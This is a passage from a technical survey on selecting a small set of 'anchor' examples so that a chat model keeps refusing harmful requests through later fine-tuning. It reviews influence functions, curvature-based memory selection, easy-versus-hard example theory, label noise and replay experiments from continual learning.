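$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_t) = -(p_t - y_t)\,(p - y)\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$$

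Its parts are:

- $p - y$, the model's error on the training example. It is close to zero for a clear-cut example with the right label, and it can be very large if the label is wrong.
- $p_t - y_t$, the model's error on the test example. If the model is right and confident there, a small change to the parameters hardly affects the loss.
- $x_t$ and $x$, the features of the two examples. Training on one affects the other more when they have strong features in common.
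- $H^{-1}$, which Koh and Liang describe as the resistance of the other training examples. If many borderline examples already pin down the parameters in some direction, one more or less makes little difference. If few do, a single example can have a large effect.

Koh and Liang checked that these parts matter by leaving some of them out when analysing a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of them made the model worse at recognising it.

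A small calculation shows both the use and the limits of the formula. Suppose we have four examples at 3, 0.25, −0.25 and −3, keep the slope at 2 and let training adjust only $b$. If we remove the example at 3, the formula predicts that $b$ will change by −0.005, and retraining gives the same answer. If we instead remove the one at 0.25, the formula predicts −0.79, but retraining gives −2.75. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, but removing this example takes away about half of it, and the boundary moves to the midpoint between −0.25 and 3. With a hundred copies of each example, removing one copy at 0.25 changes $b$ by −0.008, as the formula predicts.

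Influence functions are accurate when many examples hold the boundary in place, and much less accurate when only a few do, as in a small set of anchors. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) describes a related problem, in which removing a whole group of examples can move the parameters too far for a first-order estimate to be accurate. Adding second-order terms improved the predictions for linear models.

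### Why the formula struggles with deep networks

The derivation assumes training has reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies both conditions, but deep networks usually satisfy neither. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that $H$ may then have no inverse, in which case the parameters' response is not uniquely defined.

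Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in an image network, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters instead of from scratch. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that estimates are fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out where the errors come from. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits. Across five types of network, the correlation between the influence estimates and retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Three causes explained most of the mismatch:

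- A network trained from scratch can end up at a different solution from one that continues from its current parameters.
- To make $H$ invertible, people add a damping term, which in effect penalises moving the parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining mostly shows the effect of training for longer.

The estimates did match the effect of removing an example while keeping the parameters, and the predictions on the training data, close to their current values. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. This setting is closer to the problem of anchors than retraining from scratch is, because fine-tuning also starts from a trained model. But it assumes that all the old data are still there to hold the old predictions in place, and fine-tuning removes those data.

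Results on language models are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but many didn't contain the pattern or fact. A newer method by Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoids inverting $H$ by measuring how the losses on two examples vary together across nearby parameter settings. It predicts the results of retraining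 about as well as existing methods, or better. For now, a developer could use influence scores to draw up a shortlist of anchors, but would still have to test the shortlist by fine-tuning.

### Choosing anchors by curvature

Curvature is much cheaper to compute than influence, and two methods use it to choose what to store. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, call an example memorable if it has a high curvature weight. With two classes the weight is exactly $p(1-p)$, so the method keeps the examples nearest the boundary. After each task, it runs the network once over the data and stores the examples with the highest weights. When the next task arrives, it minimises

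$$N\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_{s} \left[m_s(w) - m_s^{\text{old}}\right]^\top K_s^{-1} \left[m_s(w) - m_s^{\text{old}}\right]$$

Here $w$ stands for all the network's parameters, and $\bar{\ell}_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on the $N$ new examples. The vector $m_s(w)$ holds the network's current predictions on the stored examples from old task $s$, $m_s^{\text{old}}$ holds its earlier predictions, and $\tau$ sets the weight of the old tasks. The matrix $K_s$ records how strongly the predictions on different stored examples move together, so two near-duplicates whose predictions shift in the same direction count roughly as one.

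Ten memorable examples gave an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 45% for ten random ones, on a sequence of six image tasks made from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten. The advantage shrank as the memory grew. With 200 stored examples on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, memorable examples gave 94.9% and random ones 94.6%. When Pan and colleagues removed $K_s$ from the method, accuracy on the digits was 94.6% with memorable examples but fell to 87.9% with random ones, so the choice of examples matters more when the training method is cruder.

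This is good evidence that borderline anchors work better than random ones, but Pan and colleagues didn't test anchors chosen for being clear-cut. The network in the CIFAR experiment also had a separate output layer for each task, so the old and new classes never competed directly. A chat model uses the same output layer for everything.

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, give a reason for choosing by curvature. Their method, which they shorten to K-priors, penalises changes in the parameters and in the predictions on stored examples. The aim is to reproduce the gradient that the full old dataset would have provided. With a linear model and every old input in memory, it does so exactly. With a smaller memory, the missing part of the gradient is approximately

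$$e \approx \sum_{i\ \text{not stored}} p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top (w - w_{\text{old}})$$

Leaving an example out of memory therefore does the most harm if the example has high curvature and its features lie in the direction the parameters have moved. Nobody knows that direction in advance, so Khan and Swaroop store the examples with the highest curvature. For a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, storing about 2–5% of the old data was often enough to match full retraining. Khan and Swaroop left randomly chosen memories out of the results because these often did much worse. On CIFAR-10, however, a gap with full retraining remained even with half of the old data in memory.

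The approximation holds only for small changes, and the old model's curvature can become out of date. In the worked example, the curvature before fine-tuning is 0.235 at $x = 0.25$ and 0.002 at $x = 3$. When $b$ has fallen to −7, the curvature is 0.001 at $x = 0.25$ and 0.197 at $x = 3$. A developer who ranks anchors by the old curvature therefore assumes that the drift will be small. Including the anchors in training from the first step makes that more likely but can't guarantee it.

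The formula also suggests how many anchors a linear model needs. Khan and Swaroop show that, however large the dataset, an ideal memory can be as small as the rank of the feature matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the old inputs vary. The worked example has two parameters, so two well-chosen anchors could be enough. But the ideal memory consists of artificial vectors instead of real examples, and computing its weights requires all the old data.

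Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, built a practical version that learns its memory vectors. In a two-dimensional test, the real inputs that most resembled these vectors were close to the decision boundary. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, memory equivalent to 0.3% of the data gave 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for replay of random examples. With memory equivalent to 2%, accuracy reached 74%, close to the 77.6% from training on all the data at once. They trained only the last layer of the network and kept the features fixed, so the setup was about as close to the linear case as a modern image classifier gets.

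### What the linear picture leaves out

In the worked example, $x$ never changes. In a deep network, the features are themselves a product of training, and every input shares them. If the model takes a training step on anchor $a$ with learning rate $\eta$, the score of another input $x$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,(y_a - p_a)\; \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_a)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the score with respect to all the parameters. The anchor helps another harmful request if the two gradients point in similar directions, and it can do damage if they point in opposite ones. In logistic regression these gradients are fixed. In a deep network they change as training goes on, so an anchor may gradually stop protecting inputs that it protected at first. Khan and Swaroop find the same problem in their own method, where the changing gradients add an error that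 no longer vanishes even if the memory holds every old example.

Shared features also change what makes an anchor borderline. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks with replay memories of different sizes. Even small memories kept the old classes separable in the network's features, but the output layer often put the boundary in the wrong place. Many boundaries classify a handful of stored examples perfectly, and most of them are wrong for the rest of the class. The gap between the features and the output layer closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. Cao and colleagues found a similar split when they probed chat models that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

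Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute part of the problem to long training, which tends to make the features of all the training examples in a class converge on a single point. A borderline anchor that converges this way becomes clear-cut. Similar requests outside the set may not move with it, so they may cross the boundary while the anchor produces no error to correct.

A real model also has many boundaries. A classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes to separate, and an example on the border between two classes may be far from all the other borders. If the model gives an example probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes, the example strongly constrains the model's scores for the first two but barely affects its score for the third. A chat model can refuse, answer, answer in part or suggest something safer, and it may draw the line differently for chemistry, locks and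 song lyrics. An anchor near the line for locks may do little to hold the line for chemistry in place.

Finally, the parameters may drift in a direction that no anchor constrains. Suppose the worked example has a second feature that is 1 for requests in Faroese and 0 for requests in English, with its own weight $v$, initially zero. If fine-tuning lowers $v$ to −7 and leaves $w$ and $b$ unchanged, the score for the bank robbery request in Faroese falls from 6 to −1, and the model now usually answers it. English anchors can't prevent this, however borderline they are, because the feature is 0 for them and so they exert no pull on $v$. A single clear-cut anchor in Faroese would pull $v$ back with a strength of 0.731.

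The loss on the English anchors would also not show whether the model had stopped refusing in Faroese. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of replay during training according to how far the model's loss on stored examples has risen above its starting level, so it can react only to forgetting that affects those examples. The method still reduced forgetting substantially when the stored data were only a substitute for the original training data, so imperfect anchors can be useful. But a developer who wants to know whether the model still refuses in Faroese has to test that separately.

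## How the number of examples and wrong labels change the answer

In the worked example, the model already had the right boundary and every anchor had the right label. Both conditions favoured borderline anchors. Research on choosing training data often assumes neither, and it tends to find that clear-cut examples train better models when examples are scarce or labels are unreliable. We need to know how much of this finding applies to anchors.

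### A theory of easy and hard examples

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, study a perceptron, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through its input space. Each input $x$ is a list of $N$ random numbers. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ labels the input according to the side of the boundary it falls on:

$$y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$$

A "student" perceptron has to find the teacher's boundary from $P$ labelled examples. The results depend on the number of examples per parameter, $P/N$. The student's error rate is the angle between the two boundaries divided by 180°, so a student whose boundary is 18° off gets 10% of new inputs wrong.

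Sorscher and colleagues first train a "probe" perceptron briefly on all the examples and use its weights, $J$, to compute each example's margin, $m = J \cdot (yx)$. They keep only the examples with the smallest margins (the hard ones) or the largest (the easy ones), then train a new student on them. They use methods from statistical physics to calculate the new student's error when $N$ and $P$ are very large.

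If the original dataset is small, keeping easy examples is better than keeping random ones, and keeping hard examples is worse. If the dataset is large, keeping hard examples is much better than keeping random ones. For sizes in between, it is best to keep examples of intermediate difficulty.

A simpler student shows why easy examples help at first. Suppose it adds up all the examples, reversing the sign of those with the label −1, and uses the sum as its weights. Each example contributes its distance from the teacher's boundary in the right direction, plus noise of length about $\sqrt{N}$ in the other directions. If $\bar{z}$ is the average distance, in standard deviations, and $\alpha$ is the number of kept examples per parameter, the student ends up at an angle $\theta$ from the teacher, where

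$$\tan \theta = \frac{1}{\bar{z}\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

With half as many examples as parameters, random examples leave this student 61° off, with a 34% error rate. Examples from the hardest tenth of a large pool leave it 87° off and barely better than guessing, while examples from the easiest tenth leave it 34° off, with a 19% error rate.

Once the student is nearly right, it learns little more from easy examples. A student that is off by an angle $\theta$ misclassifies a share $\Phi(-z \cot\theta)$ of the inputs at distance $z$ from the teacher's boundary, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

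| Student's angle from the teacher | Wrong overall | Wrong at distance 0.1 | Wrong at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60° | 33% | 48% | 28% |
| 30° | 17% | 43% | 4% |
| 9° | 5% | 26% | almost none |

At 9°, the student already gets almost every input at distance 1 right, so only examples near the boundary can correct it. Random examples therefore become less and less useful. In the theory, the error falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$ with random examples, but at least exponentially when the selection keeps a smaller and harder fraction of the dataset as the dataset grows.

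Sorscher and colleagues tested the predicted switch on CIFAR-10. They scored the images by error norm, averaged over ten briefly trained networks, then trained new networks from scratch on subsets of different sizes. The best strategy again changed from keeping easy images to keeping hard ones as the original dataset grew.

The gains from hard examples also depend on the probe. If the probe's boundary is wrong, the examples closest to it may lie some distance from the teacher's boundary. With plenty of data, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement when the probe is 10° off, and the limit rises to 46% when it is 20° off. A developer who picks borderline anchors using a model with a misplaced boundary has the same problem.

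### Small and large labelling budgets

In active learning, Hacohen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different model. They divide the inputs into an easy region, which contains a share $p$ of them, and a hard region, where each example teaches only a fraction $c$ as much. In their example, the error after $m_1$ easy and $m_2$ hard examples is

$$E = p\,e^{-m_1} + (1-p)\,e^{-c\,m_2}$$

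with $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.1$. Suppose the learner has sampled $m$ examples at random. Another easy example reduces the error at a rate of $p\,e^{-pm}$, and another hard one at a rate of $c(1-p)\,e^{-c(1-p)m}$. At $m = 1$ the easy example is 18 times as useful, but at $m = 10$ the hard one is 61 times as useful. The switch comes at about $m = 4.7$. These aren't realistic numbers of examples, but Hacohen and colleagues prove that a switch occurs for a broad class of error curves. The order can also reverse. If the easy region contained less than about 9% of the inputs, it would be better to start with the hard one.

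Their algorithm, TypiClust, chooses which examples to label in three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled data, so that similar inputs get similar embeddings.
2. Divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there will be labelled examples.
3. From each of the largest clusters that have no labelled example yet, pick the most typical one.

With a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust gave 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points more than ten random images. Both the clustering and the preference for typical examples contributed. Accuracy was lower when Hacohen and colleagues took a random or atypical image from each cluster, or when they took the most typical images without clustering, which produced near-duplicates.

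To test whether uncertain examples fail at small budgets only because a barely trained network can't tell which examples are uncertain, Hacohen and colleagues trained a separate network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to pick the examples. With small budgets, borderline images still gave poor results, even worse than when the barely trained network picked them. With large budgets, the same margins worked well.

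What counts as a small budget isn't obvious in advance. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) describes a method for determining this by comparing typical and atypical selections with random ones. At large budgets, even a crude rule that always picks the most atypical example in a cluster beat random selection.

### Why the hardest examples fail on their own

Coreset selection shows the same reversal on a larger scale. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) ranked the CIFAR-10 images by number of forgetting events and trained new networks on different subsets. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

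| Images kept | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Easiest | 91.5 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Coverage-centred | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Keeping the hardest images is the better choice when half the data remain, but a very poor one when only a tenth remains. This drop occurs when difficulty is measured by error norms as well as by forgetting events. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports 38.7% accuracy from the tenth of the images with the highest error norms, compared with 83.7% from a random tenth.

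Zheng and colleagues blame poor coverage. They measure it by the average distance from a test image to the nearest image in the kept set $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{s \in S} d(x, s)\right]$$

Common images are mostly easy and lie close together. A set that contains only the hardest tenth may leave out these dense regions, so the network never trains on the most ordinary cats and lorries. The average distance was about the same for hard and random sets when 70% of the images remained, but when 10% remained, it was 0.631 for the hard set and 0.589 for the random one.

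Their remedy, coverage-centred selection, first discards a share of the hardest images. It then divides the range of difficulty scores into 50 equal intervals and draws the same number of images at random from each. If an interval has too few images, it draws the rest from the others. The resulting set includes easy, moderate and hard images. *SubZeroCore* (2025) has a similar aim but doesn't require training a model first. It combines coverage and density in a single objective and selects examples one at a time, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of that objective.

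Poor coverage is probably only part of the explanation. The hard set's average distance was only 7% larger than the random set's, yet its accuracy was 45 points lower. Spreading the quota over all levels of difficulty, without discarding anything first, gave 59.4% accuracy when a tenth of the images remained. Zheng and colleagues reached 85.7% only by also discarding the hardest 30%. Many of those images seem to do harm when there are few others to balance them.

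Keeping only easy images isn't ideal either. With a tenth of the data, they did far better than the hardest images but only slightly better than random ones, and at every larger size they did worse than random ones. Cho and colleagues got their best result with a mixture. With a tenth of the data, their own score, which favours difficult and uncertain images, gave 55.0% when used alone and 87.1% when their sampling also included easier images.

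### Classes that differ in difficulty

Selecting examples from a single ranking can also drop whole classes. Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025), in *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data*, point out that CIFAR-10 is unusual because its classes are about equally difficult. In a dataset of 2.8 million network connections, harmless traffic is abundant and easy to recognise, while some kinds of attack are rare and consistently hard. Discarding the hardest 1% of that dataset removes all 652 examples of one type of web attack.

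Their coefficient for this problem compares the distributions of difficulty scores in the $C$ classes:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\log_2 C}\left(H(M) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} H(P_c)\right)$$

Here $P_c$ is the distribution of scores in class $c$, $M$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is the entropy. The coefficient is zero if all the classes have the same distribution of scores, and one if the distributions don't overlap. The remedy is to give each class a quota in proportion to its size, with a minimum, and to select by difficulty only within each class. When Tsai and colleagues discarded 99% of the examples in a dataset of traffic from infected computers, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points with class quotas and by 7.6 points without them.

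Harmful requests probably have this structure. Larsen found that chat models responded very inconsistently to requests for copyrighted text and very consistently to requests about self-harm. A developer who ranks all requests on one scale and keeps the most borderline would store many requests for song lyrics and hardly any about self-harm. Keeping the most clear-cut would have the opposite effect. A better method would be to set a quota for each topic first and then choose by margin within each topic.

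### What one wrong label does

In the support vector machine example, the harmful requests were at 0.5, 2 and 3, the harmless ones were at −0.5 and −2, and the boundary was at 0. If an annotator mislabels the request at 0.5 as harmless, the closest examples with opposite labels are now at 0.5 and 2, so the boundary moves to 1.25 and the model answers every harmful request below that point. The new boundary fits all five labels, so the mistake doesn't show up in training. If the annotator mislabels the request at 3 instead, no single boundary can fit all five labels, so the conflict is at least visible.

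A single wrong label matters less when there are more anchors. In this example, a logistic regression with its slope fixed at 2 is trained only on ten harmful anchors on one side of zero and ten harmless anchors at the same distance on the other. The table shows where the boundary falls when some of the harmful anchors are labelled harmless.

| Positions of the anchors | No wrong labels | One wrong label | Three wrong labels |
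|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and −0.25 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 1.90 | 2.58 |

One wrong label does far more damage among clear-cut anchors than among borderline ones, because the correctly labelled clear-cut anchors resist it too weakly at first, as they did with drift. With a hundred borderline anchors on each side, one wrong label would move the boundary by only 0.01.

Borderline anchors are the riskier choice because more of their labels are wrong. With three wrong labels out of twenty, the boundary moves past 0.25, so the model answers even the borderline requests that annotators labelled correctly. Adding more anchors doesn't help if the share of wrong labels stays the same. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, but annotators who misread a rule the same way all push the boundary in the same direction.

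The earlier table of angles shows that mistakes cluster near the true boundary. If an annotator's boundary is 9° off, 5% of the labels are wrong overall, but almost none are wrong at a distance of 1 from the true boundary, and 26% are wrong at a distance of 0.1. In the hardest tenth of the examples, about 35% of the labels are wrong, which accounts for about 70% of all the mistakes. A nearly correct annotator therefore most often mislabels the examples from which a nearly correct student could learn the most.

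Difficulty scores can make this worse, since mislabelled examples tend to get high ones. Suppose 500 examples in a set of 50,000 (1%) are mislabelled, and they have the 500 highest scores. If we keep only the hardest half of the set, 2% of the remaining labels are wrong. This rises to 10% if we keep the hardest tenth, and to 100% if we keep the hardest 500 examples. Real scores don't separate mistakes this cleanly, but Zheng and colleagues give the same reason for discarding more of the hardest examples as the set shrinks. On CIFAR-10, the best share to discard rose from zero when they kept half the images to 30% when they kept a tenth.

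### When wrong labels reverse the answer

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, extend the student-teacher theory to imperfect labels. Besides the true boundary, they have one boundary that labels the training data and another that selects which examples to keep. They then ask which selection gives the lowest error when a fixed share of the data remains. They prove two results for the case where data are plentiful compared with the number of parameters:

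- If both the labels and the selection are excellent, keeping the hard examples is best.
- If the labels are poor but the selection is excellent, keeping the easy examples is best.

The second result doesn't depend on a small dataset, so poor labels alone are enough to reverse the answer. In simulations, Dohmatob and colleagues also compared selections of hard examples with using all the data. A small, hard selection worked better only when the data were abundant and the labels were good; otherwise, using all the data was best.

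They found the same reversal on ImageNet, where one model both labelled the images and chose which to keep. Easy images produced a better new model when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 images, and hard images did when it had learned from 1.2 million. The theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes and random inputs, and real annotators make mistakes for many reasons besides a tilted boundary. It is still consistent with what Zheng and colleagues had to do to make hard examples useful.

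The theorem is less discouraging for anchors than it may seem, because several people can discuss twenty anchors until they are confident about each label, which would be impractical for 50,000. A developer who checks labels this way may be able to use borderline anchors safely. Discussion won't settle disputed examples, so a developer who needs hard labels should leave those out.

### What carries over to anchors

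All these experiments train a model from scratch, or a new classifier on existing features, whereas anchors protect a boundary the model already has. Direct tests would have to vary the size of a replay memory or the number of refusal examples, but the theory gives some idea of what to expect.

In the table of angles, an untrained student starts at 90°, where examples at every distance can correct errors. A chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests starts near the bottom row, where only borderline examples can still do so. Its earlier training has already taught it what clear-cut examples would teach, so having room for just twenty anchors is not in itself a reason to make them clear-cut.

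Experiments on image models provide some evidence for this. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a model pretrained on a large collection of photographs, using a tenth of CIFAR-10 selected by error norm. It matched or beat a model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. When Cho and colleagues trained a network from scratch on a tenth of the same dataset, also selected by error norm, it reached only 38.7% accuracy. The contrast is large, although the two experiments used different kinds of network and 5,000 images is far more than most anchor sets contain.

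Language models show a similar pattern on maths. Dohmatob and colleagues collect results for a model that solved 16.5% of problems from the AIME competition before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 59,000 worked solutions raised this to 53.3%, and fine-tuning on just 1,000 of them, selected for quality and difficulty, raised it to 56.7%. On the hardest AIME questions, where the model started at 1%, 1,000 examples raised the score to only 28.4%, compared with 52.1% for 10,000 and 64.9% for a million. The datasets differed in more than size, so these results only suggest that a few hard examples are enough when the model already has most of the skill.

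The small-budget argument still applies to two other things, coverage and label quality. Anchors about locks do little to preserve behaviour on chemistry, however much the model knew beforehand. One wrong label in a set of twenty anchors is 5% of the total, and the original training data that might have outweighed it are absent during fine-tuning.

Clear-cut examples become useful again if fine-tuning does a lot of damage. When the student is 60° from the teacher, it gets 28% of the inputs at distance 1 wrong, so training on clear-cut examples can correct errors. These examples also point more strongly in the teacher's direction than borderline ones do. This agrees with the worked example, where a clear-cut anchor repaired severe drift faster than a borderline one.

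How much of the argument for typical, varied examples applies again depends on what the model has lost. The chat models that Cao and colleagues probed had kept the features but lost many of their refusals. In the closest active-learning test, Hacohen and colleagues kept a trained network's features and fitted only a new linear classifier on top. Typical examples still worked clearly better than uncertain ones when few examples were labelled. So good features alone don't make borderline examples the right choice if the model has lost the link between those features and its response. If very long fine-tuning erases the features as well, as Luo and colleagues observed in small models, the whole argument applies again.

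To find out which situation they are in, a developer can fine-tune once without anchors and test the model on clear-cut harmful requests from many topics. If the model still refuses nearly all of them, the drift is small, and carefully labelled borderline anchors should be the most useful. If it answers many of them, the anchor set also needs clear-cut examples, especially from the topics where it stopped refusing.

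## What replay experiments in continual learning found

Replay experiments test the choice of anchors directly, because they start from a trained model and measure what it keeps. Nearly all of them use image models. Researchers divide a dataset into tasks, such as CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each, and train a network on one task after another. After each task, they store some of its examples in a fixed-size memory and mix them into training on later tasks. At the end, they measure accuracy on test images from every task. To compare selection rules, they change only which examples go into the memory.

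In the hardest version of the test, the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen. In an easier version, the researchers tell it which task each test image belongs to, so old and new classes never compete. In a third version, the classes stay the same and only the look of the images changes. Fine-tuning a chat model is probably closest to the third version, since the model still has to either refuse or answer, but the new data contain different requests.

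Random selection is the usual baseline, and it is hard to beat because its sample has roughly the same mix of examples as the old data. Reservoir sampling, a common version, gives every example in a data stream the same chance of ending up in the memory, even if the stream's length isn't known in advance.

### Central, uncertain and diverse examples

The best-known alternative is herding, the class-mean rule in iCaRL, an early replay method. Chaudhry and colleagues tried nearly the opposite in 2018, storing examples near the decision boundary on the assumption that these are more representative, according to *Improving Replay-Based Continual Semantic Segmentation with Smart Data Selection* (Kalb, Mauthe and Beyerer, 2022).

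Hacohen and Tuytelaars compared several rules. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into two tasks each, told the network which task each test image came from, and averaged the results of ten networks. The memory held 1,000 or 10,000 images, or 4% or 40% of a task's images. The table gives the accuracy over both tasks in percent.

| Images stored | CIFAR-10, 4% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
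|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 79.2 |
| Closest to the class mean (herding) | 88.4 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Highest entropy | 84.4 | 94.6 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| Most diverse gradients | 85.3 | 95.6 | 64.2 | 80.1 |
| Medium learning speed (Goldilocks) | 89.0 | 96.0 | 71.5 | 80.6 |

Herding beat random selection when the memory was small and did slightly worse when it was large. Storing the most uncertain images was worse than random selection in all four cases, by almost five points in the worst. This counts against borderline anchors, but less than it may seem, because with 50 classes in a task, the images with the highest entropy are often ones the network can't classify at all rather than ones that fall between two classes. Pan and colleagues got much better results from the examples nearest the boundary than from random ones, but their method preserves the old predictions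 instead of training on labels.

The training method can reverse a comparison between selection rules, so a ranking of rules applies only to the training method that produced it. Brignac, Lobo and Mahalanobis (2023), in *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tested herding against reservoir sampling on CIFAR-10, with 200 stored images and a network that had to choose among all ten classes. With plain replay, herding reached 52.3% accuracy and reservoir sampling 48.4%. With a method that also trains on the network's stored outputs, herding reached 30.0% and reservoir sampling 61.2%.

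Selecting for diverse gradients has a more principled motivation. Suppose the network takes a small training step on a new example with gradient $g$. The loss on an old example with gradient $g_i$ will not rise, to a first approximation, if

$$\langle g, g_i \rangle \geq 0$$

Each old example therefore rules out some training steps, and a good memory should rule out nearly the same steps as the full old dataset. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, approximate this by choosing the memory $M$ whose gradients point in the most different directions:

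$$\min_M \sum_{i,j \in M} \frac{\langle g_i, g_j \rangle}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

On handwritten digits split into five tasks, with 300 stored images, a fast version of this rule reached 82.6% accuracy and random selection reached 37.5%. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 stored images, the results were 33.6% and 28.6%. These gains are partly due to a weak baseline. Random selection kept replacing stored images with new ones, so at the end of the CIFAR-10 run only 24 of the 1,000 images came from the first three tasks, while 849 came from the last. Aljundi and colleagues also compared their rule with reservoir sampling, using digit streams in which one task had ten times as many examples as each of the others. The advantage there shrank to about nine points, 78.0% against 69.1%.

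Later comparisons are less favourable to the diverse-gradients rule. In the plain-replay test with 200 images, Brignac and colleagues measured 41.5% for the rule, seven points below reservoir sampling. With another training method, it filled the memory with images from the first task and then rarely replaced them.

Wrong labels are probably also a problem, because changing an example's label in logistic regression reverses the direction of its gradient. If a memory contains a correctly labelled request for help with a bank robbery, the gradient of a mislabelled copy points in exactly the opposite direction, so the rule ranks the copy as the most valuable possible addition. Aljundi and colleagues left such outliers out of their analysis.

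### Low, middling and high difficulty in one experiment

Few experiments compare clear-cut, middling and borderline examples under the same conditions. Kalb and colleagues ran one with a model that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained it on one collection of driving images, then on a second with the same classes but from other places, while replaying 64 images from the first. The score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

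| Images stored | Score on the old collection |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| Random (average) | 44.0 |
| Lowest loss | 39.9 |
| Middling loss | 46.2 |
| Highest loss | 25.4 |
| Lowest entropy | 41.4 |
| Middling entropy | 45.0 |
| Highest entropy | 36.3 |

Whether ranked by loss or entropy, images from the middle of the range did best, and images from either end did worse than random selection. Both middle selections also scored higher on the old collection than the best of ten random selections, which scored 44.4. Using the images with the highest loss as anchors was worse than using no anchors, because almost all of them had wrong labels. Entropy doesn't depend on the label, but the images with the highest entropy still did worse than those with the lowest.

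An image's loss or entropy here combines values from many pixels, so an image with a middling score may contain many easy pixels and some right on a boundary. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which images to store than about which distance from the boundary is best.

### Examples learned last are forgotten first

Hacohen and Tuytelaars trained ten networks on half of the classes in CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs and then on the other half for another 100, with no replay. After every epoch, they recorded which images from the first half each network classified correctly. The networks tended to forget images they had learned late as soon as training on the second half began, but mostly retained those they had learned early.

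They then grouped the test images by the share of networks that remembered them and compared this share with the group's average learning speed, the share of epochs in which a network classifies an image correctly. The correlation was 0.995. With ten networks, this compares at most eleven group averages, and whether a network will remember any single image is much harder to predict. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions, because an image counts as remembered only if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks. An image it never learned therefore has a low learning speed and also counts as not remembered. But the order in which the networks forgot the images they had learned supports the same conclusion.

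With 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 random images in replay memory, the networks still forgot the slow-learned images first. Networks with a larger memory remembered most of the same images as those with a smaller one, plus some that were slower to learn. The average learning speed of the remembered images fell steadily as the memory grew (absolute correlation 0.966).

This suggested that a memory should leave out images that will survive anyway and images that will be lost anyway. The resulting method, Goldilocks, works as follows:

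1. While training on a task, record each example's learning speed.
2. Remove the fastest $q$ percent and the slowest $s$ percent of the examples.
3. Fill the memory at random from the rest. When later tasks need space, discard stored examples at random.

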